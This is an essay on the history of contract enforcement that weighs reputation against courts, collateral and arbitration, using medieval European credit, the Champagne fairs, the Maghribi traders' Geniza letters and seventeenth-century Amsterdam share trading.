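A public verdict also protects people from false rumours and from the unfair blacklisting that Macaulay described. A cotton merchant who is the target of a rumour can ask why his accuser never took him to arbitration. If the accuser did and lost, the rumour is even less credible.

Diamond dealers played down the importance of their arbitrators. Most told Bernstein that they dealt with members and non-members on the same terms, although non-members had no duty to arbitrate. This supports Greif and Ellickson, who think people can keep order by talking to each other. But many non-members hoped to join the club, and any member they cheated could object to their admission. In the early 1980s some dealers left a new club in Los Angeles, partly because it offered no arbitration.

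The cotton trade provides a stronger argument, because the gain from breaking a promise changes with the market. If the price in the earlier example had doubled to $1.40, the merchant could have made $70,000 by selling to someone else, and his reputation might not have been worth that much. Bernstein doubts that the industry could ever make reputation strong enough to withstand such price swings. With arbitration, the merchant would owe the mill $70,500, so he could not profit from the price rise by breaking his promise.

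## The view that merchants relied on courts and collateral

Cotton arbitrators could make a merchant pay even if he no longer cared about his reputation. The sceptics think merchants in earlier centuries wanted the same assurance, and got it from courts, collateral and other people's guarantees. Much of their evidence concerns ordinary credit. *Pre-Modern Credit Networks and the Limits of Reputation*, by the legal historian Emily Kadens (2015), describes Europe from about 1200 to 1650, when coins were so scarce that nearly everyone both lent and borrowed. One firm of English wool sellers made eleven of every twelve sales on credit. The estate of William Lynn, a rich wool dealer, was worth £4,842 in 1424, including about £3,027 that other people owed him.

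Reputation helped people get credit in the first place. When the Venetian Mathys Verge came to trade in Antwerp in 1542, he relied on two established merchants to vouch for him. But lenders can't have insisted on a record of paying on time, because few people had one. Genoese merchants paid their four-month promissory notes five months late on average. A cheese seller in Prato, near Florence, waited two years for a customer to pay, then cut the debt in half. After waiting eight more months, he sold the same man roof tiles on credit, and the customer finally settled by curing pork.

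In the models of reputation, a trader either performs or cheats. Kadens thinks creditors saw a range of behaviour between the two, and even defaulters could often borrow again. Creditors took Jean de la Poterne, a Paris goldsmith and moneychanger, to a church court 16 times, and he still kept his credit. A debtor kept his good name if he admitted what he owed and paid it off in small amounts, but lost it if he denied the debt. So reputation disciplined borrowers mainly for lying, and a lender who needed his money by a certain date wanted more assurance than reputation gave him.

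### Pledges, sureties, bonds and prison

With a pledge, the lender holds the collateral until he is paid, so he may not need a court to get it. A pledge can also make up for a weak reputation. The overseas agent in the earlier example could gain 60 dinars by cheating, but would lose future business worth only 18 if one merchant dropped him. If he had left that merchant a pledge worth 42 dinars, cheating would no longer pay. But both sides have to be able to see whether he has broken his promise. This is easy with a missed payment and hard with a false report of prices in Palermo, so pledges suit loans better than they suit overseas agents.

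A surety is a person who promises to pay if the debtor doesn't. Kadens translates a dialogue from a sixteenth-century French and Dutch phrasebook for merchants, in which Morgant demands money that Gautier should have paid two months earlier. Morgant threatens to have Gautier arrested unless he gives a pledge. Gautier's friend Ferrand agrees to pay if Gautier doesn't, and Morgant allows ten more days. The risk now falls on someone who knows Gautier and can put pressure on him. Sureties also let strangers borrow. Innkeepers in Prato usually wanted a local citizen to guarantee a traveller's bill. But a surety might refuse to pay or have no money, and then the creditor was still unpaid.

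*What Kept Pre-Modern Credit Networks Afloat?*, Kadens's CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of her own article, adds penalty bonds to the list. In a typical English bond, a merchant borrowing £50 acknowledged under seal that he owed £100, on the condition that the bond became void if he paid the £50 by a set date. If he missed the date, the creditor could sue for the full £100 on the document itself, without having to prove what the delay had cost him. This made a judge's work much easier, but the bond was still worth little unless a court would enforce it. Historians also suspect that creditors often didn't enforce penalty clauses, so the threat of the penalty may have mattered more than the money itself.

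Creditors could also have a debtor imprisoned. They used prison to make his relatives and friends pay, so they could recover money even when the debtor owned nothing and couldn't easily earn anything while locked up.

Many creditors evidently sued to get a better bargain out of court. In the English village of Newmarket, 85 percent of the suits in the local court between 1399 and 1413 were about debts. In 35 percent of the debt suits, the two sides settled privately before trial, and the defendant paid threepence for permission to do so.

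Church courts offered a cheaper remedy from the late thirteenth century to the mid-sixteenth. They couldn't seize a debtor's goods, so they excommunicated him. An agent of the court filled in the names and dates on a ready-sealed summons, and a debtor who failed to appear was automatically excommunicated. If he still didn't pay, the clergy ordered his neighbours to stop eating, working, trading or talking with him, and threatened to excommunicate anyone who disobeyed. The clergy later extended the ban to his family. In the French town of Beauvais, 176 of the 234 excommunications between 1480 and 1487 were for debt.

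This system relied on multilateral reputation, but an official ran it and also punished people for not taking part. It probably worked less well than the rules suggest. In some villages of the Dauphiné, in south-eastern France, as many as a quarter of the heads of household were excommunicated for debt at about that time, and it seems unlikely that the rest refused to speak to them.

Kadens says these institutions "backstopped rather than replaced" reputation. A lender who knew he could sue could risk lending to a borrower he was less sure of.

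### A fraud built on ready money

Creditors who did rely on reputation could be fooled by a false one. The main cases in Kadens (2019), *The Dark Side of Reputation*, come from English court files of the early seventeenth century, when a cheat could gain a good reputation with a little cash. The paper opens with a modern prank by the journalist Oobah Butler. In 2017 he got friends to review an imaginary restaurant in his London shed, and it became the top-rated restaurant in the city on TripAdvisor before it had served a meal.

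William Barkam sold cloth in Thetford, a market town about eighty miles from London. By the end of 1609 he owed London merchants £835 and was hiding from them. He asked for help from Edward Moore, a prosperous local trader and another of his creditors. According to the London creditors' complaint, which is almost the only source for what followed, Moore took Barkam to London, gave him £100 and told him to buy as many goods as he could, paying about a fifth of the price and promising the rest.

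Barkam went back to the merchants he already owed. He bought in his own name, did not mention Moore, and took the goods straight to Moore's warehouse, where Moore let him keep £30 worth. Moore then sent him back with another £40 and later £30. By the end, the merchants had given Barkam a further £460 of credit. None of them asked where his money had come from or made him pay off his old debts first.

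When they finally became suspicious, Moore persuaded Barkam to flee north. Before leaving, Barkam signed over everything he owned, worth more than £100, to a front man for sixpence. Moore's apprentice told the creditors that Barkam was bankrupt and had run away. Moore then offered to buy the debts for four shillings in the pound, or 20 percent. If every creditor had agreed, he would have spent about £430, including the cash he gave Barkam, and ended up with goods and property worth about £700. Three of the largest creditors accepted and signed away their claims. Three others sued in the Star Chamber, a royal court that dealt with fraud.

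Moore accused them of paying Barkam to confess. He also argued that a royal pardon of 1609 covered the frauds. Kadens reads this argument as close to an admission that the frauds had happened, but no ruling survives.

### Why the merchants did not check

Barkam's creditors were experienced traders, and other merchants had recently brought similar accusations in open court, so the creditors had probably heard of such frauds. They seem to have taken ready money as a sign that he had recovered. They also wanted to sell. A merchant who investigates every customer spends time and money, and may lose the sale to a competitor who asks fewer questions.

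A case from 1607 shows how little sellers might check a buyer before a large sale. Eighteen cloth makers in Suffolk sold 147 cloths, mostly on credit, to a young man, Thomas Moxon, who then left the country owing them £1,343. When they had asked their London agent about Moxon, the agent had asked another agent, who thought he was honest. John Skynner, who was exporting Moxon's cloth, also told them he would trust Moxon with £500. When one cloth maker expressed doubts, Skynner and his partner, William Burton, allegedly scolded him for damaging Moxon's reputation.

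Moxon was neither a citizen of London nor a member of the Merchant Adventurers, the company that controlled the cloth trade with Germany, but the cloth makers had assumed he was both. Members of the company could have corrected them, and the Custom House could have told them that he had never exported anything, but they did not ask until he had gone. The court fined Moxon, Skynner and Burton. Kadens doubts that Moxon planned to default, since an expensive lawsuit over land could explain his debts, but the case is still good evidence of how the sellers decided to trust him.

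Merchants who did know the truth sometimes had reasons to keep quiet. In 1582 Martin Delafallia refused to say who had passed him forged bills of exchange (written orders to pay), because the forger owed him money and would never repay it if exposure ruined him. In 1596 George Lowe, an English merchant's agent in Germany, told his employer that another trader's credit was bad and asked him to keep it secret. The trader failed soon afterwards, and merchants who had not heard lost money. Models in which gossip keeps traders honest assume that people pass on what they know, but a creditor may do better if everyone else goes on trusting his debtor.

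### Cheats who stayed in business

Thetford elected Moore mayor in 1614, two years after the lawsuit, and several times after that. Burton's guild lent him money in 1623. In another case, the Star Chamber found the London merchant Maurice Llewellyn guilty of using a false debt to have a former apprentice's goods seized. Both men belonged to the Leathersellers' guild, which repeatedly asked Llewellyn to serve as a warden, including in the months after creditors publicly accused him of fraud.

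Moore's career is weaker evidence against reputation than it looks, because his victims were Londoners. Kadens suggests that cheating them may even have made him more popular at home. Greif's coalition would not have punished him either, since he had cheated outsiders. Llewellyn's case is stronger evidence against reputation, because he cheated a man from his own guild.

### Did merchants have their own law?

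Many advocates of private ordering cite the medieval law merchant as proof that traders can manage without the state. The economist Bruce Benson described it as a "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced body of law". Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, divides the idea into three claims: that this law was the same everywhere, that it was independent of other legal and political authorities, and that it grew out of merchants' customs. In the usual story, merchants at a fair elected judges from among themselves, who quickly settled disputes by rules that traders from any country would recognise.

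Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argues that none of this fits the evidence. Fairs belonged to kings, counts and abbeys, whose officers inspected the goods, checked the weights and provided the courts. The term "law merchant" was English, and in the Middle Ages it mostly meant faster procedure and different rules of proof in certain courts, which local people could use too. Customs also varied widely. Even within Lübeck's law, one rule made a merchant pay half the freight on goods saved from a shipwreck, and another the full freight.

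The idea of a single law for all merchants came largely from seventeenth-century English writers who argued about which courts should hear commercial cases. Dyble traces much of the modern version to a 1903 prize essay by William Mitchell, then a history undergraduate at Cambridge. Mitchell admitted that merchants' rules were vague on many points and differed from place to place.

These objections are convincing against a universal law, but they don't rule out private ordering on a smaller scale. Flemish guilds told members trading at English fairs to avoid the fair courts and take their disputes with each other to a judge the guild had elected. Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, accepts that merchants had their own customs but argues that these might have failed without public authorities to keep order.

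### Who enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs

The Champagne fairs matter most to this dispute because Milgrom and colleagues based their model of a private judge on them. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, argue that the judges there were public officials. The counts of Champagne appointed fair-wardens from the 1170s. By the 1220s at the latest, the wardens were holding court throughout each fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants who disliked a ruling could appeal to the count's high court and, after 1285, to the royal court in Paris.

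Merchants could also use the counts' ordinary courts, town courts or church courts, which competed for their business. A priory in the town of Provins had the right to judge cases for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and its court was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the last day.

The counts also protected merchants on the road. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, the count demanded compensation from the regent of France, saying that such attacks would lead to "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". The counts guaranteed loans as well. In the 1220s, merchants from Siena refused to lend 3,000 livres to an abbey until the count guaranteed repayment.

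Part of Milgrom and colleagues' account still holds. Fair-wardens did ban merchants who failed to pay, and a ban was useful against someone who had already taken his goods home. But the wardens were public officials who could also seize the property of anyone still at the fair. Creditors also had other ways to reach a debtor abroad. In 1292 some Florentines recovered a fair debt from a Venetian by getting their own city's authorities to put pressure on the court in Venice. *Global economic governance during the middle ages* attributes the fairs' power over distant debtors to the French king's political influence and to the fairs' importance as a market. On that account, the bans worked partly because merchants needed to return to the fairs, as the private-judge model assumes, and partly because the French king supported them.

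Relying on a ruler to enforce contracts at the fairs also had a serious drawback, because a ruler with that much power could seize the merchants' goods. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Edwards and Ogilvie report that taxes from the five other fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. They blame the fairs' decline mainly on royal policy.

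### What defenders of reputation can answer

A lender may require collateral from one borrower and trust another to repay without it, so the use of collateral in some deals does not show that reputation was weak in the rest. Some of Kadens's evidence supports this point, because sureties were especially useful to young people, foreigners and others without local connections. Suretyship also depended on reputation, since someone had to trust the debtor enough to guarantee his debt.

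But lenders sometimes wanted collateral from neighbours too, and the reply doesn't explain what kept people honest when they gave none. Some shopkeepers in fourteenth-century Prato eventually recovered as much as 99 percent of what people owed them. Reputation could explain this, but so could Prato's harsh legal penalties for default. To tell the two apart, historians would need to find similar debts that creditors couldn't enforce in court.

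Another reply is that court records overrepresent failed deals, because nobody sues over a deal that went well. The 85 percent figure for Newmarket, for instance, is a share of lawsuits, and the share of debts that ended in a lawsuit may have been tiny. Plaintiffs also had a reason to exaggerate, since alleging fraud helped get a case into the Star Chamber. Kadens's cases show that a cheat could fake a good reputation, but she accepts that nobody knows how common fraud was.

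This reply is weaker against evidence from outside the courts, such as shopkeepers' accounts and the merchants' phrasebook, which suggest that late payment was routine. It also doesn't explain why people publicly accused of fraud, or even convicted, kept their standing. The best answer is that Kadens gives only a few such examples, and that holding guild office is a poor measure of how much business someone did. Llewellyn could have lost most of his customers and still have been asked to serve as warden. Historians would need his accounts from before and after the scandal to find out whether he lost business.

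## Did the Maghribi traders really do without courts?

Historians can't tell how much business Llewellyn lost through his fraud, but they have hundreds of letters between Maghribi traders and their overseas agents. Scholars have argued about those letters since 2008. Both sides accept that the traders had courts and cared about their reputations. They disagree about whether an overseas agent tempted to keep his principal's money mainly feared a judge, the principal or, as Greif argues, other merchants he had never harmed.

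### Judges, outsiders and slow news

Edwards and Ogilvie argued in 2008 that the traders made "widespread and voluntary use" of the law. Traders usually went to a Jewish court first, but they could also go to a Muslim judge, and some recorded the same deal before both. If a debtor ignored the Jewish court, its officials could hand him over to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make people pay. Traders also used courts to create evidence. Joseph ben Jacob, a merchant from Qayrawan in Tunisia, had a court certify his dead partner's letters, in three copies, to prove that the partner had owed him money.

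Edwards and Ogilvie also point to business with outsiders. Jewish traders could not travel on the Sabbath, so they routinely gave overland shipments to Muslim business friends. The merchant Joseph ibn Awkal ran his flax trade in Egypt through what one historian calls "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". A coalition of Jewish traders had little power over Muslim agents, so something else must have kept them honest. That need not have been a court, because an agent who wanted more business from Ibn Awkal had a reason to deal honestly with him.

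They also doubt that news travelled well enough for a whole group to punish anyone. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders often disputed what others said about them, and merchants did not always act on what they heard. Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, told an unsatisfactory partner that he would never have joined him if he had "listened to what people say". The partner had evidently found someone to work with despite the talk, which fits poorly with the theory that merchants shunned known cheats. But Khalluf doesn't mention what people had said, and it may have been milder than cheating.

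Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* traces how Edwards and Ogilvie later weakened their claims. By 2012 they called courts a last resort and wrote that "no sensible conclusions can be drawn" about how much courts mattered, because nobody has comparable sets of documents. Greif treats this as a retreat, and it is, but the new position is also much harder to refute.

### Abun ben Sadaqa and the meaning of "majlis"

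In March 1055 Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote to Hayyim ben Ammar in Alexandria to complain that people were accusing him of stealing money from "the Maghribi gentleman". They brought it up whatever the conversation was about. When he greeted people in the street, they replied that he owed money to the authorities. Some put the sum at 100 dinars, and others now said 1,000. Hayyim had told Abun that he was ashamed to receive his letters, and Nahray ben Nissim in Fustat was not answering them.

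Greif used this letter in 1989 as an example of group punishment. In his account, someone accused Abun out of court of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that there was a court case. Abun curses the man who wrote to Hayyim about him on the basis of "what he heard in the court of the Head", meaning the head of the Jewish high council in Jerusalem.

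Greif answers that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean a courtyard, a reception hall or a synagogue, while the Hebrew term for a court of law is *beit-din*. On his reading, somebody picked up gossip at a gathering in the Head's hall. But he concedes in a footnote that judges could also hold a session in a majlis, so the word allows both readings.

Even if the *majlis* was a law court, Abun's sentence shows only that somebody heard something about him there, which could have been gossip. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that he had been charged, but the sentence doesn't show that. They also say that inheritance officials were pursuing him, but in their own translation he is imagining what would happen if such an official were appointed. Abun is complaining about the man who spread the story, so the meaning of *majlis* matters less than the argument over it suggests.

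The identity of the victim matters more. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that the quarrel may have been about an inheritance rather than trade. Greif, following Gil, replies that the money belonged to the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who died in Jerusalem, and adds in a footnote that this trader was Hayyim's father. If so, Hayyim may well have thought the missing money was his own, and his coldness would be an example of bilateral reputation rather than punishment by an uninvolved merchant. Nahray's silence and the gossip in Jerusalem would still be evidence of a wider reaction, but they don't amount to a boycott across the Mediterranean.

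The evidence that the news reached Sicily is indirect. Abun names nobody there, and Edwards and Ogilvie calculate that the places he mentions lie within about 315 miles of each other. Greif finds it hard to believe that Hayyim didn't tell his relatives in Palermo. The Princeton Geniza Project's catalogue entry *T-S 20.122* describes a letter that Hayyim wrote from Palermo around 1055, so people there quite likely heard the story. But Greif cites no letter in which a merchant in Sicily breaks with Abun.

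It is also unclear how much Abun suffered. In 1993 Greif wrote that other traders resumed business with Abun only after he had paid compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie checked the letters Greif cited and found no mention of any payment, and Greif gave no evidence of one in his 2012 reply. Edwards and Ogilvie add that Abun was doing business with Nahray again within four years. In August 1065, according to the Princeton Geniza Project's catalogue entry *F 1908.44AA*, he sent Nahray news of sales, a drought and the price of wheat.

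Goldberg sees more lasting damage. In her dissertation, which Greif quotes, she concludes that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping or expanding his circle of associates. Her evidence includes a later letter in which he complains that nobody "in these lands" will join in trading ventures. People may have been avoiding him, or Jerusalem may just have been a bad place to find partners.

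### Yahya ben Musa and the debtors who would not pay

Greif used the other letter to show that traders could go unpunished for cheating a trader who had himself cheated. It comes from Yahya ben Musa, a trader in al-Mahdiyya in Tunisia, whose father had sold goods there for a large merchant in Fustat named Ibn Allan. After the father died, more of Ibn Allan's goods arrived, including flax, cotton, musk and rose marmalade. Yahya took delivery and arranged their sale. Ibn Allan said Yahya had robbed him, and by about 1041 he had appealed to the Jewish court in Fustat several times. A draft of one appeal survives, and the Princeton Geniza Lab has put Goitein's translation online.

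The Princeton Geniza Lab also provides a letter in which Yahya gives his side to his partner in Egypt. He writes that people had accused him of things he knew nothing about. Then a power of attorney arrived from Egypt, authorising someone to take legal action against him, and a relative of the man it was meant for "showed it to everyone". People became hostile, he says, and "whoever owed the old man anything conspired to keep it from me".

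Greif takes this as a clear case of community enforcement, because people outside the dispute withheld money from the accused man. Edwards and Ogilvie object that "the old man" is Yahya's father, so the debtors were refusing to pay an estate. Greif had replaced those words with "[me money]" when he quoted the letter. He answers that the difference doesn't matter because Yahya had to meet his father's obligations. This seems right, since withholding money from the estate hurt Yahya too.

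But the debtors may have had another motive. Earlier in the letter, Yahya mentions that some people held back payments after barges sank on the Nile. Goitein explains in a note that merchants feared Yahya had lost valuable goods in the wreck and could not meet his commitments. So people in Tunisia withheld money from a trader who might go bankrupt, even if they thought he was honest. A big claim from Egypt would have given them the same reason to wait. Yahya's talk of hostility and conspiracy suggests that they were also angry, but he was asking his partner for help and had good reason to make his treatment sound unfair.

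Both sides also read too much into what the judge did. Yahya writes that the judge validated the power of attorney, that people then approached him, and that he "stopped the affair". Edwards and Ogilvie infer that the court cleared Yahya and that his debtors started paying again, but Yahya mentions neither a ruling nor any payment. Greif writes that no legal proceeding followed the power of attorney, but Ibn Allan states in his appeal that he had filed a suit, and that Yahya had misled his representative at the court of the Nagid, the head of the Tunisian Jews. Greif has better support for his claim that this legal effort had not got Ibn Allan his money.

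Ibn Allan relied on both reputational and legal pressure. He told the court that he had hoped to avoid exposing Yahya to the Jewish communities "in east and west", and above all in Jerusalem, where almost every community had representatives. In the next sentence he raised the possibility of going to gentile judges.

The accuser's reputation mattered too. According to Yahya, the Nagid told him that people remembered such matters and that this was not the first time Ibn Allan had behaved this way. That partly answers Edwards and Ogilvie's worry about false accusations, since people might stop believing a merchant who made too many of them.

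Yahya's name later appears on a list of people receiving charity. A boycott could have ruined him, but he had also lost copper and flax, and a Byzantine attack on Sicily had made merchants afraid to use the direct sea route between Egypt and Tunisia.

### How much the counts can show

Individual letters can be read in more than one way, so Greif also used counts. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), he reports that the documents reflect thousands of relations between merchants and overseas agents, but that fewer than six court documents may concern disputes about those relations. About 75 percent of the relations were formal friendships, which had no legal contract behind them.

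In his 2012 reply, Greif counts the court documents in Gil's main collection. Of its 745 documents, 29 come from courts, and 12 of those concern trade. Six of the 12 are contracts, three reflect disputes with overseas agents, and three are deeds that might be related to such disputes. At most six documents, or 0.8 percent of the collection, therefore relate to disputes with overseas agents. Greif also went through the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite and found at most four such disputes between Maghribi traders, all in Jewish courts. He complains that their footnotes refer to one of these cases 13 times.

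Edwards and Ogilvie reply that such counts are unreliable because the Geniza was a store for writings in Hebrew characters. Muslim courts used Arabic script, so their records were less likely to end up there. Greif points out that the collection contains many legal papers in Arabic script, that legal records are its largest group of historical documents, and that Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts in this period. Even if the court papers are lost, the merchants' letters should mention lawsuits, but by Goldberg's count only about 5 percent of them refer to legal action of any sort.

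Geography may distort the numbers more than script does. A merchant in Fustat often had to sue an overseas agent where the agent lived, and a Tunisian court would have had no reason to deposit its records in an Egyptian synagogue. Historians know about the suit against Yahya because his letter and Ibn Allan's appeal happened to survive in Fustat.

Lawsuits were probably uncommon, although nobody can put a reliable number on them. Suppose the documents reflect 3,000 relations with overseas agents, and six of them, or one in 500, led to a surviving court paper. If a court paper was ten times less likely to survive than the other evidence of a relation, then one relation in 50 ended in court. For one in ten to have ended in court, court papers would have to be 50 times less likely to survive.

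Greif's best evidence compares documents of the same type, which reduces the problem. The historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman published 105 legal documents about partnerships. Of the about 35 that concern long-distance trade, at most three (9 percent) involve a trade dispute, compared with 22 (31 percent) of the other 70, which concern local commerce and industry. Lawsuits abroad could still explain part of the gap. Greif makes a similar comparison with the estates of agents who died abroad, which by law had to go to court. He finds 13 estate cases, even though each agent could produce only one and might work for many merchants.

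Counting cases cannot measure deterrence, because a threat that works leaves little trace. Greif accepts this for lawsuits, and it also applies to group punishment. He offered only five examples of group punishment, about as many as the court disputes he dismisses as rare.

### What the courts could do to an overseas agent

Greif argues that Jewish courts could do little about a dishonest overseas agent. They could not force him to stand trial or check his report of prices in another country, and they awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments. Greif knows of seven people, Jews and Muslims, who escaped their obligations by moving abroad.

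The case that Edwards and Ogilvie cite most often fits this picture. Yahuda ben Musa, of Alexandria, formed a partnership with Abraham ben Faraj around 1075, without a written contract. Abraham avoided him for the next ten years and sent neither accounts nor money. In 1085 Yahuda heard that Abraham was in Fustat and appointed someone to sue him there. So Yahuda thought a lawsuit was worth trying, but a remedy that took ten years to begin can't have deterred Abraham much.

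Muslim authorities had more power, but involving them was dangerous. A trader named Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother and son to Fustat with goods to sell. The brother began studying with an alchemist, who then fled his debts. The authorities suspected the brother of helping him escape, so they confiscated the goods and tortured Abraham's son and another relative, both of whom died. The brother eventually got the goods back with a bribe. Abraham then asked the Jewish court to help him recover them from his brother.

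Courts could sometimes settle the sort of question that Greif thinks was beyond them. In 1098 the Jewish court in Fustat heard a claim against Joseph Lebdi, who had taken another merchant's corals to India. According to the Princeton Geniza Lab's commentary, the judges accepted that 13 dinars was a reasonable price, and the claimant's representative had grossly exaggerated the corals' size and quality. The commentary suggests that Lebdi had shown the corals to several business friends on his way out. Five men signed the settlement, which the Lab attributes to a wish to give it weight in al-Mahdiyya. The case comes from the India trade at the end of the century, so it is weak evidence about the Mediterranean in the 1040s, but it shows how a court could check an overseas agent's story if other merchants had seen the goods.

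The state authorised the Jewish courts, but the Jewish community ran them and traders often served as judges. Goitein thought that in business matters such a court had "largely the character of a merchants' court". The Princeton Geniza Lab describes another case against Lebdi, in 1098, in which "upright elders" stepped in before anyone had to swear an oath on the Torah, and the two sides agreed to wait for a representative from Yemen and India. The elders' role was much like that of the conciliators and arbitrators of the Diamond Dealers Club. If these courts were partly the traders' own organisation, their use is evidence against Greif's informal coalition, but not against private ordering.

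### What specialists in the Geniza make of the dispute

Historians who work on these papers have not fully endorsed either side. In *Making Reputation Work*, Goldberg (2011) accepts much of the criticism of Greif. She still finds that the business community, acting as a group, helped to enforce obligations, though in a "rather different" role from the one he proposed. In her earlier dissertation, as Greif quotes it, she concluded that the merchant community, not the legal system, did much of the enforcement, particularly for overseas agents.

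Ackerman-Lieberman also agrees with Greif that reputation protected a trader's future opportunities. But he finds that Jewish law influenced what traders regarded as good conduct. Law could therefore matter even if nobody sued, because people who gossip about cheating need some agreement on what cheating is. Greif accepts this and says courts had several other roles, such as registering agreements, settling accounts and making misconduct public. He concludes that the Maghribis "used the court in the shadow of multilateral reputation", reversing Mnookin and Kornhauser's phrase.

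The philosopher and jurist Maimonides wrote a code of Jewish law in Cairo in the late twelfth century. Traders still widely used informal agency at the time, according to *Historical Agency*, a Jewish Review of Books review of a book by the historian Mark Cohen. Greif cites Cohen's finding that Maimonides tried to expand the legal options in such arrangements, and infers that traders had been managing without those options. That inference is reasonable, but the attempt may also mean that some traders wanted more legal protection than they had.

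Bernstein set out her network reading of the traders in *Contract Governance in Small World Networks* (2019). *The Fatimid Iqrār Genre*, a recent work from Coproduced Religions, examines a type of legal document that exists in both Jewish and Islamic versions. It also describes traders of different faiths using each other's religious institutions. This supports Edwards and Ogilvie's view that Maghribi traders had access to more than one legal system, but it doesn't show whether an overseas agent in Palermo worried about being sued.

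### The letter nobody has found

The two sides now agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept that the traders used courts for some disputes and that reputation supported the unpaid exchange of services between formal friends. Even in 2008, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that two of Greif's five cases, including Abun's, involved something between bilateral and fully multilateral punishment. They compared it to the gossip that Macaulay's manufacturers heard at country clubs.

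Edwards and Ogilvie still disagree with Greif about who punished a cheat. They think only people who knew one of the parties did, while Greif thinks any Maghribi merchant had reason to avoid a known cheat. The two sides also disagree about whether the traders relied on courts much less than European merchants did. The evidence supports Greif's view that merchants rarely sued their overseas agents, but it also supports Edwards and Ogilvie's view that the surviving letters show little about how many merchants took part in the punishment.

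A letter in which a merchant turns down a capable overseas agent for cheating someone the merchant didn't know would strongly support Greif. A few such letters from different ports would come close to proving his case. To judge how much courts mattered, historians would need a court register from a city like Qayrawan or Palermo that showed how often foreign merchants sued their agents and whether they got their money. An agent's own explanation of why he chose not to steal would be even better evidence, but few people would put that in a letter.

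## Did the first share traders keep contracts the law would not enforce?

The Maghribi letters leave it unclear what a court would have done to a dishonest overseas agent, but the legal position in the Amsterdam share market is easier to establish. From 1610, Dutch law let buyers back out of certain share contracts, yet traders kept making those contracts for the rest of the century, sometimes for ruinous sums. London traders did much the same after Parliament made many of their contracts void in 1734.

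### Shares, forwards and options

The Dutch East India Company raised its capital from the public in 1602. Within a few years, an investor who wanted his money back had to sell his shares. A share existed only as an entry in the company's books, so the seller had to go to its office and have the bookkeeper move the share to the buyer's account. Traders quoted prices as a percentage of a share's original value. At a price of 490, a standard share of 3,000 guilders cost 14,700 guilders. A labourer earning 0.9 guilders a day would have needed more than 50 years to earn that much.

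A forward contract let a trader bet on a share's price with less money than buying the share required. When the contract fell due, the seller could transfer the share, or the losing side could pay the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Traders also used options, which give the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a fixed price in return for a fee called a premium.

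A trader could sell a forward without owning any shares. This was a short sale, and he would profit if the price fell before he had to deliver.

Isaac le Maire, the first great short seller, was a founding director of the company who had left its board in 1605 after a quarrel over his expenses. In 1609 he and his partners sold many forwards. The directors complained that the group had sold many times more shares than it owned and was spreading bad rumours to push the price down, which could hurt widows and orphans who needed to sell. Other shareholders replied that the price had fallen because the company was badly run and spent too much on war.

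The government sided with the directors and banned short sales on 27 February 1610, but people who owned shares could still sell them forward. Sellers now had to register each forward sale with the company within a month, and the bookkeeper put the shares in a separate account until the contract fell due. Short sellers could not comply because they had no shares to set aside. If the seller failed to register the deal, the buyer could have it declared void.

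Le Maire's bet failed soon afterwards. The price began to rise after March 1610, probably because the company paid its first dividend, and his group lost an estimated 45,000 guilders. He left Amsterdam the following year.

The government repeated the ban in 1621, 1623, 1624, 1630, 1636 and 1677, which suggests that traders were ignoring it. Their printed contracts included a clause in which both sides gave up the right to rely on the ban. The later bans declared any contract with such a clause void, but all known surviving printed forms contain it. One of the men who used these forms, Vincent van Bronckhorst, was a judge on the High Council, which heard appeals from the province's main court.

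### What a losing buyer gained by walking away

The ban gave the buyer in a short sale a one-sided bet. Suppose he agrees to buy a standard share at 490, or 14,700 guilders. If the price rises to 530, he collects 1,200 guilders from the seller. If it falls to 450, he owes the seller 1,200, but he can refuse to pay and ask a court to cancel the contract. A seller who expects this will not make the deal.

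The seller might still trust a buyer who had enough to lose. Suppose the buyer earns 400 guilders a year from share trading. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, his future trading is worth nine times that, or 3,600 guilders. If nobody will deal with a defaulter, he will pay the 1,200 he owes. He will default only if the price falls more than 120 points, to below 370, because he would then owe more than his future trading is worth.

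The price did fall this much, from about 490 in 1664 to 315 in the autumn of 1665, during a war with England. The buyer in the example would then owe 5,250 guilders, and he would keep his word only if he expected to earn at least 583 guilders a year from trading. With nine such contracts, he would owe 47,250 guilders and would need to expect 5,250 a year, about as much as 19 labourers earned.

### De la Vega's traders

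In *The extralegal development of securities trading in seventeenth-century Amsterdam*, Stringham (2003) argues that the fear of losing business was enough to make traders pay. His main source is Joseph Penso de la Vega, a stockbroker and writer who described the market in a dialogue, *Confusión de confusiones* (1688). De la Vega's characters call the legal way out of a contract an "appeal to Frederick", after Frederick Henry, the Dutch chief executive from 1625 to 1647.

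The passage that best supports Stringham is de la Vega's claim that a trader's word is "held sacred even in the case of a price difference of 50%". He probably means 50 points, or only about a tenth of the market price at the time, because he usually gives percentages of a share's original value. He is also describing deals that people struck in a rush when news arrived. They did not deny these deals afterwards, but that is easier than paying a heavy loss months later.

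De la Vega says that many buyers used the ban to repudiate their contracts, but only when "unforeseen losses" forced them to. Others were expected to pay at least what they had available, and some gradually paid the rest after selling their last valuables.

Traders with less money dealt in ducaton shares, which were bets on a tenth of a standard share. They paid a cashier a small fee to record each deal. On the first day of each month, two members of the exchange told him the price, and the losers paid in cash. A court ruled that this was gambling, so a loser could refuse to pay without invoking the ban. De la Vega says these traders still paid more punctually than people who dealt in full shares.

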